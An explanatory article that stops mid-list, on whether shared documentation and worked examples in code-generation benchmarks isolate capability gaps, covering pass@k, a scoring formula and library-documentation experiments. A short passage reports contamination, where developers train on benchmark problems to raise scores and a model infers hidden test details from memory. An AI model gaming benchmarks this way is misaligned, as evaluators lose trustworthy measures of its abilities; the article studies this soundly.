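# Whether Giving Every Model the Same Documentation and Worked Examples Isolates Capability Gaps in Code-Generation Benchmarks

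## What a code-generation score measures and what goes into the prompt

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to compare language models. For each problem, a model reads a description and writes a program, and test software runs the program to check whether it works. A model's score is the share of problems it solves. Readers usually interpret a difference between two scores as a capability gap, meaning a difference in what the two models can do.

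That step is less safe when the problems depend on a particular software library. Take ndonnx, a Python array library that was released in 2024 and kept changing through 2025. Suppose one model's training data ended before the release, another's ended a year after it, and the second model scores higher on a set of ndonnx problems. The second model may be the better programmer, or it may just have been trained on a lot of ndonnx code. A natural remedy is equal context, a test design in which every model receives identical documentation and worked examples, in the hope that any remaining difference comes from ability. EsoLang-Bench, a benchmark of deliberately obscure programming languages, uses this design. Whether the comparison is then fair depends on some formal conditions about how training and prompt combine in a score, and on what happens when researchers try it.

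### From a program to a score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that set the pattern for many later benchmarks. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, which already contained solutions to published exercises. For each problem, the model received a function's signature (its name and inputs) and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, and wrote the rest. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then checked the program inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad program can do no harm. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Comparing a program's text with a reference answer is less reliable, because very different programs can do the same job. Chen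 and colleagues found that text-similarity scores for right and wrong programs overlapped heavily.

Language models produce text by random sampling, so the same model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. The usual measure, pass@k, allows for this. It is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* generated programs passes all tests. Generating exactly *k* programs and looking gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number *n* for each problem, count the *c* programs that pass, and compute

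$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs drawn at random from the *n* are all failures, and the symbol in front stands for an average over the problems. If a model writes five programs for one problem and two of them pass, the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for *k* = 1. For *k* = 3, there are ten ways to draw three programs, and only one of those draws contains no passing program, so the value is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the benchmark has one other problem and the model never solves it, the model's pass@1 is 20% and its pass@3 is 45%. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)³, which gives 0.78 instead of 0.9, is biased.

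A score therefore depends on both the model and the test procedure. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one try per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Scores also depended on temperature, which controls how varied the sampled programs are. For one of the smaller versions of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred.

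The model does not normally see the tests, so it can fail for missing a detail that only the tests specify. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects, in which the model gets a problem report and the project's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found material faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, are broken.

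Tests can also pass programs that never use the library a benchmark is meant to test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, built one benchmark on ndonnx and another on numba-cuda, a second library from 2024. They noticed that models solved some problems by writing equivalent code of their own instead of calling the library. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of recently added or changed library functions, rules out such solutions with a monitor that checks that a passing program calls the function under test.

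### What the prompt can hold

Context is everything that a model has in front of it at test time. One of the ndonnx problems from Zhang and colleagues shows the possible parts. The job is to multiply every element of an array by a number, and a prompt for it could contain:

- instructions, which state the job and the form the answer should take
- the signature of the function that the model must write, here `apply_gain(x, gain)`
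- documentation for the library functions involved: `asarray` turns a list or a number into an ndonnx array, and `multiply` needs at least one of its two inputs to be such an array
- worked examples, which are other problems with their solutions
- the library's own source code
- an error message from an earlier attempt, for instance the complaint that neither input is an ndonnx array

Benchmarks differ considerably in what information they put in the prompt. Liu and colleagues divide the information about a library function into its name and signature, usage examples, a plain-language description of its behavior, and its source code, and they include or omit each one. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) covers successive versions of three popular Python libraries and adds context in steps. At the lowest level, the prompt contains only the code around a missing function call.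 The next level adds a description of the missing function with its name blanked out, and the one after that adds the library's version number. A last condition gives the name and the version but withholds the signature, so the model must supply the arguments from memory.

The terms for counting worked examples come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has instructions and no worked example, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several, which for GPT-3 typically meant 10 to 100, as many as would fit in the prompt. These terms can be slightly misleading in programming, because many HumanEval docstrings list sample inputs with the correct outputs. Such a prompt is still zero-shot in the ordinary sense, since the samples show what the function should return and not how to write it.

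In what Brown and colleagues called in-context learning, a model reads an instruction, some demonstrations, or both, and then continues with the next instance of the task, while its weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. Despite the name, they left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognizes one from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the phrase for cases where the model appears to be learning something new. The ambiguity matters in practice for a library, because one model may learn a function from a manual page while another uses the page only to recall it.

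Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's weights. Before the test, developers train the model further on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, according to Brown and colleagues.

Someone also has to choose which documentation goes into the prompt, because a whole manual may not fit or may make the relevant page hard to find. In retrieval, a search program picks passages that seem relevant to the task and inserts them into the prompt. According to *Learning from Execution* (2026), this is the common approach for private libraries, whose code rarely appears in public training data and for which further training is often impractical. In Liu and colleagues' retrieval condition, the search program takes the five best matches from a pool that covers every candidate function in the same field. If those matches don't include the right function, the model's failure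 is weak evidence about how well it reads documentation.

With oracle documentation, the benchmark supplies exactly the pages that a task needs, so the model doesn't have to search for them. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the prompt contains the signature and a description of every library function that the solution requires. This condition is idealized because it reveals which functions matter, which a working programmer would have to find out.

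### What the model brings with it

A model has prior exposure to a language, library or task if its training data covered it, and the degree of exposure varies. In the three libraries that Cipollone and colleagues tracked, between 33% and 71% of the public functions were added, removed or given a new signature over the versions studied. A model trained on many examples of a library can therefore still write a call that was correct a few releases ago but no longer is.

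Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, so they estimate indirectly what it has seen. Zhang and colleagues paired recent library versions with models whose training had probably ended too early to include them. Liu and colleagues have each model try every task three times without documentation, and they keep a task for a given model only if all three attempts fail. This method adapts to each model, but a model may also fail because the task is hard rather than because the function is new to it. As a partial check, they require that a stronger model be able to solve the task once it has the documentation.

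Contamination is a narrower problem that occurs when the benchmark's own problems or answers end up in training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the problems. It lists routes ranging from automatic scraping of benchmark files to deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher score. The newest evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), in which researchers gave base models (models before any training as assistants) a few solved examples and one test problem, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four HumanEval problems in order, each with its reference solution, and reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". In total, 96.3% of HumanEval's problems leaked this way from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, compared with 9.1% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.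 *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes such leaks from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains toward a benchmark's style and format without using its test problems.

Having read a lot of code from Django, a Python framework for websites, is prior exposure, which most people would call part of learning to program, whereas having read the exact fix used as a benchmark's answer key is contamination. Some cases fall between the two, such as a Django task in SWE-bench Verified whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not specify. While working on this task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled, apparently from Django's public release notes, that such a parameter was added in about version 4.1, and reasoned that the hidden tests would check the new behavior.

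Prior exposure most obviously gives a model knowledge of a library's interface, such as which functions it offers, what they are called, and which arguments they take in which order. A programmer can look all of this up, but the manual doesn't explain which steps a particular problem needs or which edge cases could break them. Working that out takes reasoning. The ndonnx task above falls near the border between interface knowledge and reasoning. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, a small model of an older generation, had the information it needed in its prompt, which included the oracle entries for both `asarray` and `multiply`. It still passed its input straight to `multiply` without converting it, and the program stopped with a type error.

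Liu and colleagues try to sort such failures by giving each failed program one of six labels. The labels separate, for example, a call to the wrong function or a call with wrong arguments from faulty logic in the surrounding code. A language model, GPT-5-mini, assigns the label where simple rules cannot. Cipollone and colleagues include a task that tests only whether the model remembers an interface. The model gets just a function's full name and a version number, and must write out the signature.

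### Elicitation, the harness and DevBench

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. It covers the wording of the instructions, the answer format, the temperature and the number of tries. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, manages files and runs the code. HumanEval needs little more than a sandbox, but an agent that edits files and runs commands depends on the harness at every step. Before publishing results on SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested its setup by reproducing the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* mentions several faults in the evaluation framework that the team found and fixed in the process. The research group Epoch AI warns on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, that it significantly upgraded its scaffold, another word for the harness, in February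 2026. Its scores from before and after that date come from different test conditions.

Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026), in *DevBench*, tried to control many of these things at once. Their benchmark has 1,800 code-completion items in six programming languages. Each item shows the code before a gap and usually the code after it. The model fills the gap, and hidden checks run on the result. The designers meant every item to be solvable from the visible code. They found early on that the prompt's format could change scores considerably, so they gave all nine models the same template, with explicit instructions and demonstrations of how to fill a gap. They consider the remaining differences a more reliable sign of the models' own ability.

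"Solvable from the visible code" here means that the prompt contains the requirement, while knowledge of the language has to come from training. For example, one JavaScript item consists of a two-line comment and the first line of a function. The comment describes an object on which the `in` operator tests whether a number lies within a range. To write it, a model must have learned in training that JavaScript's Proxy feature can intercept that operator.

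The best of the nine models, GPT-5.5, reached a pass@1 of 43.5%. Across the 54 combinations of model and language, scores on items about using library functions correlated only weakly with scores on items about inferring what a piece of code is for (rank correlation 0.16). This is what one would expect if interface knowledge and reasoning were partly separate skills, though the two groups of items differ in other ways too. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored between 33.5% and 44.6% in five of the languages but 0.0% in C#, where its answers also had no measurable textual similarity to the reference solutions. Yet the language model that Kumarappan and colleagues used to judge relevance and helpfulness gave those C# answers 9.26 out of 10. A fault in how Mistral Medium 3.5 formatted its answers, or in how the harness read them, would explain this combination better than ignorance of C#.

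## What equal context can and cannot control in theory

Equal context applies the reasoning behind DevBench's shared template to the documents in the prompt. If one model receives a manual and another relies only on its training, the manual may explain the difference between their scores. Giving both models the manual rules out unequal access to it as an explanation.

### The case for identical documents

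Comparisons between people and language models have gone wrong because the two weren't given equal context. Earlier work had suggested that models process sentences with deeply nested clauses less reliably than people do. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, pointed out that the people had received instructions and substantial training, while the models had received neither. When given a simple prompt with much less material than the human training, large models outperformed the people.

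*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on a set of interactive puzzle games, defends a shared prompt on practical grounds. The official leaderboard gives every model the same short system prompt and no tools, so that the comparison is "apples-to-apples". If developers could each build a special harness for the games, the rankings would partly reflect their skill at harness engineering. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with the plain prompt and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with both. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

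Shared documents also make a result easier to check. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) prints the whole manual that models receive for Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands, and its dataset includes the manuals for the other four languages. Anyone can read the text, look for omissions and run the same test on a new model. Identical text does not control the whole procedure, though. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a study in which one model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five inference engines, the programs that run a model, even though the weights, prompts and hardware were the same.

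### How a manual changes the gap

Write $S_m(c)$ for the score of model *m* under context *c*, and $S_m(0)$ for its score with no added documentation or examples. The lift is the difference, $L_m(c) = S_m(c) - S_m(0)$. For two models A and B, rearranging the terms gives

$$[S_A(c) - S_B(c)] - [S_A(0) - S_B(0)] = L_A(c) - L_B(c)$$

The left side is the change in the score gap when the context is added. It equals A's lift minus B's lift, so the gap stays the same only if both models gain the same number of points. This is true by arithmetic for any benchmark. Giving both models identical documents does not guarantee equal lifts, so whether the lifts are equal has to be measured.

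Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found a case where two models' lifts were far from equal. They tested small language models on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points. With the same two solved examples before every question, Qwen2-1.5B led by 16.6 points. Qwen2-1.5B's lift from the examples was therefore 20.4 points higher than Llama-3.2-3B's. Unlucky phrasing is unlikely to be the cause, because Li and Ni averaged over 16 combinations of instruction wording and answer order.

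Llama-3.2-3B's score fell when the examples appeared in the same block of text as the question, but not when Li and Ni presented them as earlier turns of a chat. The lower score therefore did not reveal a gap in what the model knew about the questions. The format reversed the effect of examples in only 16 of 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, mostly with Llama-3.2-3B. The models were also small and answered multiple-choice questions, and larger models writing code may respond more evenly.

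However, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 15 models under three versions of a shared prompt and found that a typical model's overall score moved by 0.034 between versions, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Strong and weak models stayed apart under all three versions, but models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places. Adding a manual is a bigger change than rewording a prompt, but the same pattern is plausible for manuals. Unequal gains from the same manual are most likely to mislead when two models' scores are close.

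Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, described the same problem in psychology as an aptitude-treatment interaction, in which people with different aptitudes gain different amounts from a given treatment, such as a teaching method. He cited an experiment in Vienna in which some groups watched a sound film while matched groups read its soundtrack as text. Average comprehension was nearly the same, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. An examiner who showed everyone the film and another who gave everyone the text could therefore have disagreed about how much mental ability mattered. A benchmark designer makes a similar choice when deciding between manual pages and worked examples.

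### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula makes it easier to see what a shared manual does. Suppose each problem requires one library function. Let *q* be a model's problem-solving skill, meaning its chance of solving a problem once it knows the function. Let *k* be the share of the library's interface that it already knows from training, and *r* the chance that it learns an unfamiliar function from the manual. Its expected score is

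$$S = q\,[k + (1-k)\,r]$$

Without a manual, *r* is zero and the score is *qk*. Suppose models A and B have the same skill, *q* = 0.7, but different prior exposure, with *k* = 0.8 for A and *k* = 0.4 for B.

| Condition | *r* for A | *r* for B | Score of A | Score of B | Lift of A | Lift of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 0 | 0 | 56.0% | 28.0% | – | – | 28 points |
| Both learn half of what they lack | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.0% | 49.0% | 7.0 | 21.0 | 14 points |
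| Both learn all of it | 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 14.0 | 42.0 | 0 points |
| A learns much more than B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 68.6% | 40.6% | 12.6 | 12.6 | 28 points |

The 28-point gap without a manual comes entirely from prior exposure, since the two models are equally good at solving problems. When both learn everything they lack, the gap disappears, as the test's defenders hope. It disappears because B had three times as much to learn as A and so gains three times as many points. An unchanged gap therefore doesn't show that the comparison was fair from the start.

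When both models learn half of what they lack from the same manual, half of A's advantage from prior exposure remains. These 14 points do not reflect a difference in problem-solving skill. If the models have equal skill $q$ and learn the same share $r$ of what they lack, the gap is $q(1-r)(k_A - k_B)$, where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the shares they already knew. The gap reaches zero only if the manual teaches them everything they lack or they had the same exposure to begin with.

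In the last row, the gap is back at 28 points and the lifts are equal, but the manual still matters to the comparison because the source of the gap has changed. If B learned from the manual as well as A does, it would score 65.8% and trail by less than 3 points.

The formula also shows why the design is useful. Suppose model A has less skill but more exposure (*q* = 0.6, *k* = 0.9) than model B (*q* = 0.8, *k* = 0.5). Without a manual, A leads 54% to 40%. If both learn everything in the manual, B leads 80% to 60%. If both learn only half of what they lack, B still leads by 3 points.

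Real problems often need more than one unfamiliar function. The ndonnx task described earlier needs both `asarray` and `multiply`, so a model has to know or learn both, and the bracket in the formula is squared. For the models in the table, the gap is then 33.6 points without a manual and 22.4 with *r* = 0.5. The manual therefore removes a third of the gap, compared with half when each problem needed only one function. When problems use more of a new library, the manual removes a smaller share of the exposure advantage.

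The formula does not allow for negative lift, which can occur when a manual confuses a model. It also leaves out the possibility that worked examples raise *q* itself by teaching a way of solving problems.

### Is learning from a manual part of capability?

The last row of the table is a capability gap if *r* counts as a capability, and mostly an artifact if it doesn't. The strongest argument for counting it comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which introduced the original ARC puzzles. Chollet argues that developers can "buy" performance on a known task with prior knowledge or training data, without making a system any better at handling new tasks. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, relative to its priors (what it starts with), its experience, and how much the tasks demand that it generalize. For each task the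 measure is roughly

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Under this definition, *k* is something to control for, but Chollet says there is no reason to control for the strategies that turn experience into knowledge, because "they *are* intelligence". On that view, a model that learns 90% of what it lacks from a manual would be more capable, in a central sense, than one that learns 30%.

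But *r* also depends on exposure. The names `asarray` and `multiply` also exist in NumPy, the standard Python array library, so a model trained on a lot of NumPy code should use an ndonnx manual more easily. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy on Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the gain to the models' prior knowledge of Python. Chollet admits that the line between learning strategies and knowledge is subjective, since knowledge helps a system acquire skills. And *r* can reflect something as narrow as Llama-3.2-3B's trouble with inline examples, which few people would call a lack of intelligence.

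Whether a score should include *r* depends on how the score will be used. A company with a private library will give the model a manual anyway, so it should want the score to reflect *r*. A researcher who wants to compare only problem-solving skill should exclude *r*, but a shared manual does this only if every model learns nearly everything in it. It seems best to treat *r* as a capability separate from *q*, and not to call a mixture of the two "reasoning".

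### Conditions for isolating problem-solving skill

The documentation must be complete, and the models must be able to use it. Sharma and Chopra checked completeness with unusual care. One of them wrote solutions to most of the benchmark's problems in all five languages, using only the manuals from the prompt and an interpreter, the program that runs the code. They infer that models do not fail for lack of information. That seems right, but the person writing the solutions could run a draft, see the error and revise, while a model in the basic test condition has to write its program in one attempt. A complete manual makes it possible for *r* to equal 1 but does not show how close any particular model comes.

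Scores must also stay away from both ends of the scale. On EsoLang-Bench, the strongest models solved all 80 tasks in Python, a ceiling effect. On the same tasks in Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks, every model scored 0%, a floor effect. Neither tie shows that the models are equally able. The four frontier models on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard at its release in March 2026 were also close to the floor, with scores from 0.10% to 0.50%. Ceilings distort lifts as well, because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points. Even in the middle of the scale, equal lifts in points can remove different shares of each model's failures. In the last row of the table, both models gain 12.6 points, which removes 29% of A's failures but only 18% of B's.

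The comparison also requires that nobody has fitted the context to one of the models. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) discusses the equivalent problem in vision research. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested, which also depends on incidental obstacles. One research group cropped photographs into ever smaller patches, which it chose by testing people. People's accuracy collapsed below a certain size, while that of neural networks declined gradually, and the group took this as a fundamental difference between human and machine vision. When other researchers chose patches by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as abruptly.

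Both parties in the original experiment saw identical images, but the images suited only one of them. A benchmark designer can repeat this mistake by revising a prompt until a favorite model does well and then using it unchanged for every model. Firestone advises equating the test conditions in some cases and accommodating each party with different materials in others. Experimenters who study reward, for instance, do not offer rats money. Benchmark designers can similarly accommodate each model by tuning its prompt separately.

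Identical settings outside the prompt can also have unequal effects. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a model that can either answer directly or reason at length first, on the GSM8K mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) per response. It scored 51.55% in ordinary mode. In a separate run with extended reasoning turned on, it scored 8.4%, because the reasoning used up the limit before any answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens brought the ordinary-mode score to 93.18%.

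Finally, the benchmark needs enough problems. With the 80 that EsoLang-Bench has per language, the 14-point gap between 63% and 49% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points, if the two models' results are treated as independent. A change in the gap is harder to measure because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. Under the same assumption, it would take more than 180 problems to show that the drop from 28 to 14 points was not due to chance. Testing both models on the same problems usually reduces these figures, since some problems are hard for every model.

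The variety of tasks matters as well as their number. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) compared models across many subjects and 100 versions of the prompt. Rankings were fairly stable across prompt versions but varied more across subjects. This is a reason to include several libraries in a coding benchmark before drawing conclusions about programming in general.

### Four different scores

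Much of the disagreement about fair comparison comes from running together four quantities that all go by the name of a model's score:

- The score as shipped, $S_m(0)$, is what the model achieves with its default settings and no added documents. It includes whatever the model learned about the library in training. For a user who has no manual to paste in, that knowledge is a benefit and not a bias.
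- The score under shared context, $S_m(c)$, is what equal context measures. It depends on prior exposure, on how well the model learns from this particular text, and on problem-solving skill.
- The model's best score is the maximum of $S_m(c)$ over every context and harness that could be tried. Finding it is the job of elicitation. Testers can only try some of the possibilities, so in practice they establish a lower bound.
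- The score after equal training is what the model achieves once testers have fine-tuned it on the same task-relevant data as its rivals. This is the aim of train-before-test, which tries to even out exposure where a manual leaves it as it was.

A model's best score can't be lower than its score under shared context, as long as the shared context is among those tried. But the gap between two models' best scores can be larger or smaller than the gap under shared context, or have the opposite sign. In the table, A scores 63% and B scores 49% when both learn half of what they lack. If a tester finds a presentation of the manual that raises B's *r* to 0.9, B reaches 65.8%, above A's score under the shared version. Whether B's best score is higher than A's depends on how much the same effort would raise A's score.

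The ARC Prize Foundation separates two of these quantities by running two leaderboards. The official one uses the shared prompt, and a community leaderboard accepts self-reported results with any harness. The foundation warns against reading community scores as progress toward general AI, though it expects the best harness ideas to end up in commercial models. This division is reasonable, but the official score can be far below what a model can do with help.

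A model's best score matters more when the question is what the model can do at all. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speech. Nim learned some signs but never acquired the grammar. Because the researchers had removed an obvious obstacle, that failure is better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been. Similarly, a model's failure is stronger evidence of a capability gap when testers have adapted the prompt and harness to that model than when they use one shared prompt.

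Fine-tuning every model on the same data and comparing the final scores can hide differences in how efficiently the models learn, because a slow learner and a fast one may reach the same score. Chollet's method for a fair comparison instead sets a fixed level of skill, requires similar prior knowledge, and compares how much experience each system needs to reach that level.

### Why prior exposure cannot simply be subtracted

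Correcting a model's score for prior exposure would require measuring that exposure. Chollet thought it generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully, and recommended comparing only systems whose prior knowledge is similar enough. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether commercial language models meet that condition.

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked for public information on train-test overlap, a measure of contamination, for the flagship models of 30 developers. They included only models with results published before September 2024. Only 9 of the 30 had adequate public information. Four had open training data that others could search, and the developers of the other five had published overlap statistics and explained their method. The researchers obtained new information on three more models by contacting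 developers.

The omission can matter a great deal. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues note that OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on programming-contest problems and said there was no contamination. An outside test later found that GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Methods that use a model's behavior to detect overlap between training and test data rely on assumptions about how the model was trained, and they can fail if the developer has trained it not to reveal its data. Overlap is hard to estimate even with full access to the training data.

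Even complete overlap figures would not be enough, because they would cover only contamination, while *k* in the formula stands for general knowledge of the library.

Even if *k* were known exactly, the effect of exposure could not simply be subtracted, because exposure does not add a fixed number of points. In the formula, each unit of *k* adds $q(1-r)$, which depends on the model's skill and on how well it learns from the manual. In the last row of the table, giving B all of A's prior knowledge would close 19.6 points of the 28-point gap, and giving B the same ability as A to learn from the manual would close 25.2. These add up to 44.8 points, more than the whole gap, because each improvement reduces the effect of the other, so no single share of the gap can be attributed to exposure.

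One also cannot work backward from the scores to a model's skill, because testing with and without documentation gives two numbers and the formula has three unknowns. In the table, documentation raises A from 56% to 63% and B from 28% to 49%, which fits two equally skilled models that each learned half of what they lacked. The same four scores would also result if both models learned everything they lacked, A had a skill of 0.63 and already knew 89% of the interface, and B had a skill of 0.49 and already knew 57%. The remaining 14-point gap could therefore be left over from differences in exposure, or it could be entirely a difference in skill.

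A third measurement could roughly settle the matter. LibEvoBench's task of writing a function's signature from memory gives some indication of *k*. To estimate *q*, testers can pose the same problems in a language that every model knows well, as Sharma and Chopra did with Python and JavaScript. This works only if problem-solving skill is the same in both languages. That may be close to true for an ordinary new library, but it is much more doubtful for Brainfuck, where a programmer must build even addition out of single steps along a row of memory cells. A perfect score in Python is therefore a poor estimate of *q* for Brainfuck.

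## Experiments that add library documentation to the prompt

The most direct way to measure how documentation affects the gap between models is to run the same models on the same problems with and without it. Most of the experiments here use Python, which every tested model can write, and a library that the models can use only poorly or not at all without documentation.

### Two early experiments

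*DocPrompting* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2022) describes a retrieval system for software manuals. One of its test sets, tldr, tests whether models can write shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system. No command in the test portion appears in the training portion. T5, a small model fine-tuned on the training portion, matched the reference answer exactly in 0.76% of cases without manuals and 9.16% with them. Codex, which got three worked examples instead of fine-tuning, went from 8.94% to 9.29%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 8.18 percentage points to 0.13.

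The manuals mainly helped T5 find the right command. Without them, Codex named the right command 27.5% of the time and T5 only 10.0%. With them, Codex did so 31.2% of the time and T5 30.3%. When Zhou and colleagues told both models which command to use, the manuals raised T5's score by 9.6 points and Codex's by 10.0, and Codex stayed between 9 and 10 points ahead. In this case, the manuals made up for T5's poorer knowledge of command names but not for its poorer use of the commands. T5 had practiced writing answers from manual passages and Codex had not, so the comparison is not a clean test of equal context.

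In *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2023) varied the kind of information about a library included in the prompt. Models had to solve image tasks with VisProg, a library of 20 functions, using either 20 worked examples, a description of every function, or the functions' source code. On a set of questions about pictures, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tied at about 51% with worked examples. GPT-4 led by 15.7 points with descriptions and by 5.1 points with source code.

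The choice between descriptions and source code reversed the ranking of two weaker models. Llama-2 beat StarCoder 24.7% to 5.3% when both read descriptions, but lost 6.9% to 27.3% when both read source code. Patel and colleagues attribute this to Llama-2 having been trained mostly on ordinary text and StarCoder mostly on code. Both models received the same documents in each comparison, but which one learned a new library better depended on the documents chosen.

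VisProg was already public, so some of the models might have been trained on it. To check, Patel and colleagues replaced the function names with synonyms. GPT-4's score with worked examples fell from 51.1% to 49.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 51.4% to 33.7%. They conclude that some familiarity with VisProg had affected GPT-3.5's results. The original tie therefore depended partly on prior exposure, even though both models' prompts contained the same 20 examples.

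### NdonnxEval and NumbaEval

Using a library newer than the models' training data avoids much of this problem. Zhang and colleagues built two benchmarks, NdonnxEval and NumbaEval, for *To See is Not to Master*. NdonnxEval has 169 tasks for ndonnx, a library of 179 functions. NumbaEval has 187 tasks for numba-cuda, a library of 725 functions for running Python code through CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips.

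Five experienced programmers studied the documentation and wrote tasks that resemble real requests. They avoided copying examples from the documentation and left out tasks that one obvious call or plain Python could solve. A typical NdonnxEval task needs four or five functions, and a typical NumbaEval task needs six or seven. For each task, an annotator wrote a solution and ran it against the tests to confirm the task was solvable.

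The experiments mainly compare a prompt with no documentation to one with oracle documentation. The models are old because the libraries had to be new to them. The table gives pass@1 in percent and lifts in percentage points.

| Model | NdonnxEval, no docs | NdonnxEval, oracle | Lift | NumbaEval, no docs | NumbaEval, oracle | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 15.86 | 30.36 | 14.50 | 8.13 | 13.10 | 4.97 |
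| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.36 | 38.05 | 17.69 | 10.59 | 17.97 | 7.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.37 | 52.60 | 29.23 | 16.04 | 24.97 | 8.93 |
| LLaMA3.1-70B | 27.99 | 48.58 | 20.59 | 35.88 | 44.22 | 8.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.22 | 37.87 | 10.65 | 29.95 | 39.04 | 9.09 |

Documentation helped every model on both benchmarks, but the gains on NdonnxEval ranged from 11 to 29 points. The gap between the best and worst scores grew from 12.1 to 22.2 points, and the larger LLaMA model's lead over the smaller one grew from 12.1 to 18.2 points.

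Some pairs of models switched order when documentation was added. DeepSeek-V3 led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 3.9 points without documentation and trailed it by 14.7 with it. This 18.6-point shift exceeds the margin of error, which is about 14 points if the four scores are treated as independent. DeepSeek-V3's small gain from documentation is odd, since it is by far the largest model in the table. The study's main experiments capped every answer at 800 tokens, and if the cap applied here too, it may have cut off DeepSeek-V3's long answers.

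On NumbaEval, adding documentation raises the five models' scores by 5 to 9 points and leaves their ranking unchanged. A tester who used only this benchmark would conclude that documentation hardly affects comparisons between models.

*Learning from Execution* repeated the comparison with a partly different set of models. On NdonnxEval, oracle documentation raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 12.19% to 44.79%, Qwen3-32B from 24.26% to 51.48%, and GLM-4-Plus, a large commercial model, from 34.91% to 56.21%. The weakest model gained the most, and the gap between the weakest and strongest models halved, from 22.7 points to 11.4. Adding the same kind of documentation to the same tasks can therefore widen the gaps in one group of models and narrow them in another.

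Even for a single model, the lift measured under one setup may be a poor predictor of the lift under another. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 8.9 points on NumbaEval in one study and 1.3 in the other. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten varied answers per task, while *Learning from Execution* set the temperature to zero for this comparison and included starter code in the prompt.

### What oracle documentation leaves unsolved

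Even with oracle documentation, none of the eight model runs reached 60% on either benchmark. *Learning from Execution* sorts the remaining errors into three levels and gives an example of each:

- **A single function:** Asked to smooth a series of numbers, a model called `len()` on an ndonnx array, which does not support it. It also called `ndx.average`, which does not exist.
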